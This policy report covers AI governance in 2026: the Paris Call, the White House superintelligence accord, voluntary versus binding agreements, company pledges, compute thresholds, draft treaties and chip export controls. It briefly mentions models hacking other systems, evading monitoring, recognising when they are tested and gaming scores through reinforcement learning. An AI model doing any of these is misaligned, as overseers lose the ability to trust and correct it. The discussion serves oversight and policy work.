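Official lists of the signatories differ. The Dutch government's list, from the morning of 10 November, has nine states and nine companies. The latest dated list, in Stanciuc (2026), *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, is from that evening and has six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, the tenth being Japan's Sakana AI. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) reports the same numbers from the Canadian prime minister's office, plus four research and civil-society groups.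 The Dutch list probably counted some attendees as signatories, since Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* lists its three extra states, Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, as participants but not signatories. The call remains open, so any of them could still join.

The strength of the promises varies with the verb. The wording below comes from the full text published by the Government of the Netherlands.

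| Wording | Who | Subject | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| "commit to implement" | Developers | Mechanisms to shut down models within their control, including during training | When to use them |
| "commit to disclose" | Developers | Capabilities, limitations and known risks | To whom, when and in how much detail |
| "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk, support" | Developers | Evaluation by independent experts | Who decides what is appropriate |
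| "commit to ensure strict compliance" | All signatories | Safety standards that national authorities set or recognise | What to do where no such standards exist |
| "agree to publish" | All signatories | Non-sensitive findings of evaluations, in a standard format | What counts as sensitive |
| "commit to offer" | Policy makers | Confidential channels for whistleblowers | Whether to protect them by law |
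| "recognize the need" | Policy makers | Clear liability for large-scale damage | Whether to legislate |
| "acknowledge" | Developers | The risk from stripping a model of its safeguards | Any action |

The promise on shutdown mechanisms is the firmest, and it covers a company's internal use of a model as well as its public products. An outsider could at least ask whether such a mechanism exists. The promise on outside evaluation is much weaker. Besides the qualification in the table, it applies only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a developer that currently allows no outside evaluators could argue that it already complies.

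National authorities alone determine what "strict compliance" requires, so a company's promise is only as demanding as its country's standards, and it has no content where there are none. The clause on incidents, quoted earlier, is no firmer, and the contents of a planned shared repository will be decided later.

The signatories stress the urgency of "tangible and immediate results" but name no deadline, secretariat or procedure for checking progress. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the call has no means of enforcement. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he did not object to its contents but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* also found it unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

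### A "morally binding" accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is further from a treaty, because no other country is involved. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

The accord describes four layers of control, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes. A company monitors its models during training and deployment for dangerous capabilities and attempts to hack other systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an external auditor or evaluator checks it independently. A committee of independent directors oversees the other three layers and makes sure problems get fixed. The accord names no common auditor or test method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so two companies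 could pass quite different audits.

Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* criticizes the accord's wording. The author used to negotiate agreements with companies for CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks. By law, such agreements must be effective, verifiable and enforceable. In the accord, the companies "believe" that each of them "should" implement the four layers. The author says any government lawyer would strike out those words because nobody can prove them false. The companies use "will" only when they promise to meet regularly about standards. This criticism is a little too harsh, since the companies also state near the end that they "are committed to doing this" whether or not the law requires it. But they set no date or penalty for that commitment.

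Nine weeks later, after a meeting with the six companies on 3 December, the White House announced dates. The companies had agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They are also to announce a process for monitoring their models' alignment by that day. They "committed to" having minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and they "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance. The dates made the accord more precise but no more binding. In January, outsiders will be able to check whether each company has hired an auditor, whereas most of the Paris Call can't be checked in this way.

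Opinions on the accord vary with opinions on regulation. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, sees it as a path towards a standard for self-regulation and in many ways a positive step. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), thinks the accord moved in the opposite direction from Trump's June order, which set up voluntary government scrutiny of frontier models before release.

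The ratings in this table are rough judgements based on the four texts.

| Text | Agreement between states? | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | Yes | High for parties, once in force | Low | Low to moderate |
| EU AI Act | No, EU legislation | High | High | High |
| Paris Call | Partly, since companies also signed | None in law | Low | None |
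| White House Accord | No | None in law | Low at first, moderate since 3 December | Low: companies choose their auditors |

### Why soft instruments win

Supporters of voluntary agreements argue that they are quick to make, need no ratification, can be revised as the technology develops, can include companies and are easy to leave. They conclude that such agreements are the natural choice for governments facing a technology that changes every month.

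Two classic articles help to test this claim. Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, largely support it. They accept that hard law makes promises more credible, but argue that governments often do better with softer forms. These are easier to achieve, require states to give up less sovereignty and help them compromise when they are unsure about the future. Abbott and Snidal therefore see soft law as a reasonable solution in its own right, and sometimes as a step towards harder law.

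Other scholars had observed that states keep most of their treaties without any threat of punishment, and had inferred that enforcement matters little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* that states mostly sign treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway. They define an agreement's depth as how far it makes parties depart from what they would have done without it. Deeper agreements create a greater temptation to cheat, so they need stronger enforcement.

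The invented race in the previous section shows why. At a 5% risk of disaster, a state gains 2 by cheating on mutual restraint, so a pledge will not stop it if the loss from breaking the pledge is less than 2. At a 10% risk, a state that trusts its rival has no reason to cheat, and a declaration backed by good information might be enough. Voluntary agreements can therefore work in a stag hunt but are much less promising in a prisoner's dilemma.

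**Voluntary agreements are quicker to reach.** Macron secured the Paris Call at a single meeting, while the Council of Europe convention is still not in force more than two years after its adoption. Abbott and Snidal argue that binding agreements are harder to negotiate because governments examine every word more carefully when it will bind them. By the reasoning of Downs and colleagues, a text is also quick to agree if it requires nothing new of governments. The New Delhi declaration attracted far more signatories than Bletchley's, and MeriTalk notes that it stresses "industry-led voluntary measures". Treaties can sometimes be quick too. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain finished negotiating their partial ban on nuclear tests in less than two weeks in July 1963, and it was in force by October, but they had been discussing a ban for years and all three wanted this one.

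**Voluntary agreements need no ratification.** This matters most in the United States, where the Constitution lets the president make a treaty only if two-thirds of the senators present agree. With all 100 present, that takes 67 votes, so 34 senators can block it. Neither party has held 67 seats since the 1960s, so a treaty on AI would need substantial support from both. The United States signed the Council of Europe convention under President Biden but has not ratified it.

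But most international agreements the United States makes are not treaties in the constitutional sense. Presidents conclude them as executive agreements, which also bind the country under international law, either on their own authority or with the approval of a simple majority in both houses of Congress. The two-thirds rule therefore cannot fully explain why Washington prefers voluntary texts. The harder problem is that a president would probably need a new statute to limit private training runs, whatever form the international agreement took.

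Ratification is easier elsewhere but still slow. In Britain, the government lays a treaty before Parliament and may normally ratify it after 21 sitting days unless either House objects. Britain signed the convention on the day it opened and had not ratified it two years later. Portfolio suggests that such delays also have a political reason: once the convention is in force, its Conference of the Parties will start to interpret it and could gradually build up expectations of what members should do. Governments may be hesitating because of this process, which would give the treaty some depth.

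**Voluntary agreements can change with the technology.** An amendment to the Council of Europe convention takes effect only after every party has accepted it, whereas the White House and six companies added deadlines to their accord after one meeting. Abbott and Snidal count this flexibility among the main attractions of soft law because states can learn what works before they commit themselves, which is a strong argument when nobody yet knows what to measure.

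Flexibility also allows promises to become weaker. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, so that it could adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. That may be reasonable for a company in a race, but it means the promise can lapse when others most need it. States can also build flexibility into a treaty. Under the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances, a two-thirds majority of parties can tighten the limits on chemicals already covered, and the change binds all parties without new ratifications.

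**Voluntary agreements can include companies.** Normally only states and international organisations become parties to treaties, but companies have the models, the staff and most of the evidence about risks. Companies can sign a voluntary agreement alongside governments, but it covers only those that choose to sign. Google and Meta signed the White House Accord but not the Paris Call. Microsoft signed the Paris Call but not the Accord, although its chief executive attended the White House meeting, as Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reported. A treaty covers companies indirectly, by obliging states to pass laws that also apply to unwilling companies.

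**They are easy to leave.** A government or company can abandon a pledge without announcing it. After Donald Trump won the 2024 election, FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* asked the 16 companies that had made safety commitments to the Biden White House whether they would keep them. Only some explicitly said they would, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. Treaties can be easy to leave too. A party may withdraw from the Council of Europe convention for any reason with three to four months' notice, but it must do so openly, in writing.

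Guzman offers a reason why governments might want agreements they can leave with little penalty, even when they intend to comply. When someone breaks a domestic contract, they pay damages to the other side. When a state breaks a treaty, it loses reputation or suffers retaliation, and the other parties gain little or nothing from its loss. Tougher terms reduce the number of violations but make each one more damaging for everybody, so states that expect some violations may sensibly choose weaker terms. This reasoning is much weaker for a disaster that would badly harm every country, because deterring even a few more violations would bring a large benefit.

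The five premises mostly hold, but they explain the choice between binding and voluntary agreements only for governments that want a rule at all. An administration that rejects global limits on AI would still reject them if the procedure were easier. Sovereignty better explains its position. Governments guard their sovereignty most closely in matters of national security, which is why even the Council of Europe's negotiators secured a treaty only by leaving defence out of it.

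### Whether companies kept their promises

Researchers have tested the main company pledges since 2023, chiefly by comparing them with what the companies publish.

The oldest voluntary commitments are the eight that the Biden White House secured from seven companies in July 2023, including security testing and information sharing. Another nine companies joined later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores the public disclosures of all 16 against a rubric based on the commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little over half. For protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

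These scores measure disclosure. A company may guard its weights well and have good reason not to publish how, so a zero does not prove neglect, but outsiders cannot tell which companies are careful. High scores are also ambiguous because, as FedScoop cautioned, companies might have done the same work without the White House pledge. Downs and colleagues made the same point about treaties.

In the Seoul commitments of May 2024, companies went further. They promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025, to define in it what level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risk below that level. Sixteen companies signed at the summit and four joined later. Twelve of the 20 published frameworks, so most companies acted on the promise that had a clear deadline and a visible product.

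The quality of the frameworks is another matter. Stelling, Murray, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the twelve on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best practice found anywhere among the twelve would have reached 52%. The standard is stricter than anything the companies had promised in Seoul, so low marks do not show that they broke their word. They show how little the word required. (The researchers work at SaferAI, a group that campaigns for stronger risk management and has since signed the Paris Call.)

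Vague wording also makes it hard to establish a breach. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of violating the Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro in March without publishing full safety information at the same time. Google replied that it was meeting its public commitments. The companies that signed had promised to be transparent about how they apply their frameworks but had set no deadline for doing so after a release, and no body had the authority to settle the dispute.

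The G7's Hiroshima process relies on developers to report on themselves. In February 2025 the OECD launched a questionnaire in which developers describe how they follow the G7's voluntary code of conduct, and it publishes their answers. The OECD's analysis of them, *How are AI developers managing risks?* (2025), covered 20 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, a large group of Japanese companies and some very small organisations. Meta, xAI and the leading Chinese developers did not take part. Everyone responds to the same questions, so the answers can be compared, but the OECD does not grade them or check whether they are true.

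## Limits on computing power

The company pledges of the past three years depend on words such as "intolerable" and "appropriate", which each signatory interprets for itself. A limit on computing power would replace those words with a number that is the same for everyone. That is much of its appeal, and people who draft treaties on frontier AI usually start with such a limit.

### Why compute became the favoured target

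A developer needs data, algorithms and compute to make a model. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the standard argument for regulating compute rather than data or algorithms, which anyone can copy at almost no cost.

Researchers have given four reasons why compute is easier to govern than other inputs to AI. Large-scale training is detectable because it takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that uses a lot of power. Compute is excludable because a government can keep chips from a buyer far more easily than it can keep a published method from a reader. It is quantifiable because developers can count operations and inspectors can count chips. Finally, a few companies dominate key steps in making the chips.

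Nvidia, in California, designs most of the world's AI chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, using lithography machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, can build. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and the American company Micron make almost all of the fast memory the chips need. The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could together cut off almost any buyer, but the other three are on the United States' side in its rivalry with China. A limit would therefore be much easier to enforce against China than against the United States, which is an obstacle to a treaty between the two.

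Sastry and colleagues also listed weaknesses in their proposal. Algorithms and hardware would improve, small specialised models might be dangerous, and controls would give countries a reason to evade them or build separate supply chains.

In early 2024, developers still usually improved their models by making training runs bigger. Each GPT model from OpenAI had taken roughly a hundred times as much compute as the one before, and GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP to continue the pattern, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* OpenAI broke the pattern with GPT-5, after the very large GPT-4.5 had disappointed. The first stage of training, pretraining, teaches a model to predict text. Developers now get much of their progress from a second stage, reinforcement learning, in which they reward the model's successful attempts at tasks such as writing code.

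The world also has far more chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts global AI computing power at the equivalent of about 20 million H100s. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that performs almost 10^15 operations a second and is a common unit for comparing other chips. At full speed, all those chips would complete 10^26 FLOP in about an hour and a half, so a run of that size now uses a small part of the world's computing power.

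### Four rules that people call compute limits

| Rule | What it restricts | Where it exists | Main ways round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on one training run | The FLOP in a single run | Draft treaties only | Better algorithms, more compute after training |
| Cap on total capacity | The chips a country or company may have | No agreement between states | Hidden or rented chips |
| Reporting threshold | Nothing by itself; developers above it have extra duties | EU and California | Better algorithms, models just below the line |
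| Control on chip sales | Who may buy or rent chips | US rules on China | Smuggling, rental abroad, home-made chips |

Freezing total capacity would preserve the United States' five-to-one advantage over China in AI supercomputers. An equal cap at China's present level would require the United States to switch off four-fifths of its capacity. A cap on single training runs would avoid a dispute over total capacity, because both countries have enough chips to reach any limit anyone has proposed. However, the country with more chips could still run more experiments and serve more users.

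The computing thresholds now in law all trigger duties such as reporting, rather than limiting the size of a training run. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose a systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP. It requires developers to publish safety information and places more duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

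*Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that the high American thresholds follow an executive order by President Biden, which required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP until Trump revoked it in January 2025. The paper also notes that the EU can designate smaller models if they pose a systemic risk. California's threshold is fixed until legislators change it.

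### Working out the size of a run

For most current models, training compute is roughly

6 × parameters × tokens.

Parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts, and a token is a piece of text, on average a little shorter than an English word. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more operations per parameter.

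Training a model with 2 × 10^11 parameters (200 billion) on 2 × 10^13 tokens of text (20 trillion) takes 6 × 2 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^13 = 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. That is more than twice the EU threshold and about a quarter of California's, so the model would give its developer extra duties in the EU but none under California's SB 53. If the developer halved both the parameters and the text, the run would take 0.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below both thresholds.

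Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only these active parameters belong in the formula. A very large model can therefore take fairly little computing power to train. Computing power used for reinforcement learning also counts toward the total under both laws, but it is harder for outsiders to estimate.

### How better algorithms erode a threshold

When researchers find more efficient training methods, developers can reach the same capability with fewer operations. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates the gain at about sixfold a year. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) uses an older estimate of threefold.

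If the computing power needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a tenfold reduction takes log 10 ÷ log 6 = 1.29 years, or about 15 months. After that, a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need less than 10^25. If the yearly reduction is threefold, the tenfold reduction takes about 25 months. The table below continues the calculation. Its last column assumes the chips run at 40% of their top speed, which is typical for large runs.

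| Years from now | FLOP for the same capability, threefold gains | FLOP for the same capability, sixfold gains | H100s for a three-month run, sixfold gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 32,500 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 5,400 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 900 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 150 |

The smaller installations in the last column are harder to detect. A site with 32,500 chips needs its own large power supply, while 150 chips fit in a handful of cabinets in an ordinary data centre.

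How much this matters depends on what the threshold is for. A threshold meant to single out the leading developers can work for as long as they keep making bigger training runs, but one meant to stop a particular ability from spreading, such as help with designing a pathogen, fails as soon as a model with that ability can be trained using less computing power than the threshold.

Recent disclosures from Anthropic suggest that even leading developers can stay below a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said on 4 December that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than that to train and many took far less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026). His colleague Sam McCandlish said that these included models that had advanced the frontier, and that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute used for Claude. In IT之家's *Anthropic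 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, McCandlish also says that because the rules rely on 10^26, they have already failed to cover an incident involving Hugging Face.

Anthropic's figures are strong evidence against using 10^26 operations as the only test of whether a model needs oversight, but weaker evidence against limiting compute as such. They weaken the case for capping single training runs more than the case for capping total capacity, because a company also needs chips to serve customers and to run the many experiments that lead to better algorithms. McCandlish himself still regards compute as an important foundation of AI research.

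The erosion may also speed up. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year before. If algorithms everywhere began to improve sixfold every six months instead of every year, a tenfold saving would take less than eight months, and no treaty body revises its limits that often.

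### What a training threshold leaves out

Running a finished model is called inference, and it takes about two operations per active parameter for each token. The model in the example above would have to produce 6 × 10^13 tokens, three times as many as it was trained on, to use as much compute as its training did. A popular product can produce that many. More importantly, developers can improve the answers by having the model reason for much longer before it replies. A hundred times more reasoning takes a hundred times more compute per answer, but the training compute stays the same.

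Scher and colleagues accept that their approach has a limit. They write that once somebody has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe merely by running, governments must control inference as well as training, which would be more invasive. They give this as a reason to act before such a model exists.

In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, which transfers some of the large model's abilities at a fraction of the cost. Suppose the small model has 7 × 10^9 parameters and learns from 10^12 tokens. By the formula, the run takes 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a five-hundredth of the larger model's training compute. That is far below both legal thresholds. The small model will usually be weaker, but it may still have the skill that worried people.

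Lawmakers can include distilled models in a legal definition. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute. The AI Act's preamble says that the EU's compute count should include the computing used to generate synthetic training data, but a developer that copies a rival's answers will not know how much computing produced them. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) treats unauthorised distillation as a security problem and calls for developers to report attempts to the government and to one another.

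Chips training the same model have to exchange results constantly, so developers put them in one building with very fast connections. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a distributed training method in which groups of chips work separately for hundreds of steps between exchanges. It reduced communication about 500-fold in their tests, on models much smaller than frontier models. If such methods work well enough at large scale, a developer could spread a large training run over many sites, each too small to attract attention.

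The draft by Scher and colleagues lets anyone own as many as 16 H100s without monitoring, which would have cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 40% of top speed, 16 chips would take about five years to perform 10^24 FLOP, the largest run the draft allows. Five such groups working together would take one year. The draft forbids this by treating chips as one cluster if they are "networked to perform workloads together". It also limits their total memory to make such runs harder. But an inspector would still have to discover that five small groups of chips, perhaps in five countries, were working on the same model.

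### Ways to repair a threshold

One response is to lower the computing threshold as algorithms improve. Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company thinks it trains more efficiently than they do. But if algorithms become six times more efficient each year, a tenfold cut makes up for only 15 months of progress, and further cuts would soon cover universities and small companies. Within three years, the equivalent of a 10^26 run would take 150 chips, as the table shows. Scher and colleagues see the same problem with a lower monitoring limit. If the trend continued, they argue, even home computers would eventually be dangerous, and they consider monitoring those morally undesirable.

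Rules can instead apply to companies. Anthropic's proposal would cover a developer that trains models using more than 10^25 FLOP and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. A year earlier, Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* mentioned revenue of about $100 million as a possible cut-off. Such a rule spares start-ups and doesn't depend on how efficient any one training run was. But it would exempt a developer with modest revenue and a research budget of $900 million, even if that developer gave away one of the best models in the world. A treaty would also have to cover state laboratories, which may have no revenue and a secret budget.

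A third option is to base the rule on what models can do. OpenAI's suggestion of perplexity, mentioned earlier, is an attempt at this. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants each laboratory to promise not to cross a limit based partly on pretraining loss (the same measure on another scale) until it has reached a given milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. Loss has an advantage over compute because it reflects improvements in algorithms.

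Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the proposal but pointed out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. His comparison of four OpenAI models, as reported by IT之家, shows the consequence using loss and Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests. A lower loss means better prediction, and a higher index score means a more capable finished model.

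| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan also warned that developers could manipulate the measure once it became a target, and that limiting only pretraining might lead them to use more reinforcement learning, which can teach models to raise their scores in unintended ways. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi adds that results vary with the test data and with how each developer divides text into tokens, so the figures are hard to compare between companies.

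Kaplan would combine measures including capability tests on finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and outside auditors in the laboratories. Such tests come closer to the actual danger, but they have a serious drawback for a treaty because developers can test a finished model only once it exists and could be stolen, whereas they can estimate compute before a run starts. Kaplan also notes that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which makes good results less reassuring.

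Compute no longer works as a dividing line between safe and dangerous models, but it is still useful as a first filter. A government can use a low compute threshold to determine which training runs it hears about in advance, and then use capability tests to decide what happens next.

### What the draft treaties would limit

Drafts of a compute treaty have existed since at least 2023. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, with features borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. Other proposals would let only an international institution train the largest models. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) compares several of these. Bilge would give a joint laboratory the sole right to exceed 10^23 FLOP, Miotti and Wasil would give a multinational consortium the sole right to exceed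 10^24, and Cass-Beggs and others would base the limit on a "tolerable" level of risk, without giving a number.

The draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California is the most detailed. MIRI has long argued that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and the draft is correspondingly strict.

| Provision | Level | Effect |
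|---|---|---|
| Monitored Threshold | 10^22 FLOP | Larger runs need approval and monitoring, and may use only approved methods |
| Strict Post-training Threshold | 10^23 FLOP | No larger runs to train existing models further |
| Strict Threshold | 10^24 FLOP | No larger runs at all |
| Covered chip cluster | More than 16 H100s or the equivalent | Allowed only in monitored facilities |

The United States and China would form an Executive Council that decides by consensus, and each could veto the decisions of the treaty's technical body. Other states could join, and those that stayed out would lose access to AI chips. Coalition members would locate existing chips, track new ones and check how their owners use them. The draft also bans research that would make AI more capable, because its drafters recognize that more efficient algorithms would weaken a cap on compute alone. They cite an estimate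 that one invention, the transformer (the design behind nearly all current language models), saved as much compute as about two years of ordinary progress.

These limits would let existing models stay in use but make their successors illegal. The drafters estimate that training two well-known open-weight models of 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP, so the treaty would have prohibited both. The model in the worked example used 24 times the limit.

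Algorithms have improved since the draft appeared in November 2025. If the sixfold estimate is right, after a year of progress a run of 10^24 FLOP achieves about what 6 × 10^24 did then. A developer could therefore probably train a model as capable as either 2025 model without exceeding the limit. Scher and colleagues said their plan would be technically sufficient "if implemented today" and that delay would weaken it.

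They also concede that the treaty would give up the American lead, expose sensitive information to inspectors and hurt the technology industry, and that neither government is worried enough to sign it. They argue that a 10% chance of extinction would justify these sacrifices, and propose starting with confidence-building and transparency. They say a pause by the United States alone would not be enough, because it might last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. An agreement between only the United States and China might last a couple of years.

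A limit on computing power would be a very deep agreement, as Downs and colleagues use the term, so governments would be strongly tempted to cheat. A reporting threshold would be shallower, but it would at least give governments experience of counting compute together.

### American controls on chips

With no treaty, the United States limits China's computing power on its own. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* describes how the rules have changed since Washington first restricted sales of advanced chips in October 2022. Nvidia designed chips that fell just below the first performance limits, so Washington tightened the limits a year later. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced a worldwide licence requirement, which the Trump administration declined to enforce. Chinese companies could then legally rent Nvidia chips in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore.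 Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that rented chips abroad supplied about 24% of China's AI computing power by October 2026.

In December 2025 Trump allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 to China in return for a 25% fee. Reuters' *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says* (2025) reported that officials saw this as a compromise between selling China the newest chips and selling it none, because they believed that selling none would help the Chinese chipmaker Huawei. From then until May 2026, the US government approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced chips to Chinese companies. If suppliers delivered all of them, and each had about as much computing power as one H100, they would make up 4% to 5% of the world's AI computing power.

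The rule of November 2026 mostly closes the rental route. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that will give a company headquartered in China, or in another listed country, access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores 15,824, so the threshold is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, like those of online shops. It also requires licences for most advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

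At 40% of top speed, 750 H100s perform about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP in three months. A Chinese company renting that many could exceed MIRI's proposed limit within weeks but would need about thirteen months to reach the EU's threshold. The American rule therefore acts as a rough cap on Chinese companies' training outside China. Like the other limits, it will weaken as algorithms improve, because the same 750 chips will do more each year. The rule counts chips in one data centre or in several linked ones, which gives customers a reason to try spreading training across separate sites.

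China is trying to reduce its reliance on American chips. In January 2026 officials told some companies that they would approve H200 purchases only in special circumstances, such as university research, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* found that Chinese companies had put more effort into their own chips since the first bans, and that Huawei's were increasingly good enough for commercial use, though slower than Nvidia's. If these efforts succeed, the supply chain will split in two and lose much of the concentration that made compute an attractive basis for a future treaty.

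### China's draft controls on AI technology

On 16 October 2026 China proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to its catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) points out that in recent years the catalogue has mainly listed technologies on which other countries depend, such as rare earth processing. Companies had until 15 November to comment, but they must register any export of technologies on the draft list from the day of the announcement until the final list takes effect. ChinaTalk found no precedent for this interim registration and thinks Beijing is collecting data before it decides what to license.

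China's draft export restrictions would apply to the core technology of certain models trained on "important data", according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). These models would have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage and safety. Exporters would need a licence to transfer such a model's weights or source code, or to deploy it abroad. Technology that is already open would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler procedures, so the draft does not end China's policy of releasing open-weight models.

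Neither trigger measures compute. A hypothetical model with 2 trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active, could train on 30 trillion tokens with 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold, and still reach China's size limit. The 200-billion-parameter model in the earlier example is above the EU's threshold and far below China's limit, so negotiators could not simply merge the existing rules. The top-ten test has the advantage that it moves with the frontier and remains effective as algorithms improve. But somebody has to do the ranking, and a model's legal status can change when a rival releases a better one.

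Some of the controls have a safety purpose that other governments share. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), the technologies that China would prohibit outright include AI tools that generate malicious code able to attack critical infrastructure. China's commerce ministry says the controls are meant to prevent misuse, keep AI under human control and promote international governance.

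### What the controls do to trust

American observers read the draft mainly as a move in the trade dispute. In The National's *China targets AI technology exports with new controls* (2026), Wendy Cutler, a trade specialist and vice president at the Asia Society's policy institute, says that the "fragility of our trade truce cannot be overstated" and expects the United States to retaliate. The draft came weeks after Trump and Xi had agreed to start their dialogue on AI. Washington has restricted models as well as chips. According to Báo Quảng Ninh's *Trung Quốc siết chặt xuất khẩu công nghệ trí tuệ nhân tạo*, the Commerce Department told Anthropic in June 2026 to stop foreign nationals from using its strongest models, and later lifted the order.

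The controls also make a compute treaty less likely. Washington says openly that it restricts chips to stay ahead, which adds to Beijing's suspicion of American proposals for restraint. The rules also change often. Since 2022 Washington has tightened them, extended them worldwide, abandoned the extension, allowed China to buy better chips and then cut off its access to rented ones. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably doubt that any American promise about chips would last beyond the next policy review.

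The controls have not stopped the two governments from talking. Washington released the rental rule on 16 November, and Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen three days later. The United States could also offer to loosen the controls, which China wants, in exchange for a limit on training runs. But chips are hard to take back. If China later broke the agreement, it would keep the extra computing power it had received for signing.

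## Verifying that states and companies comply

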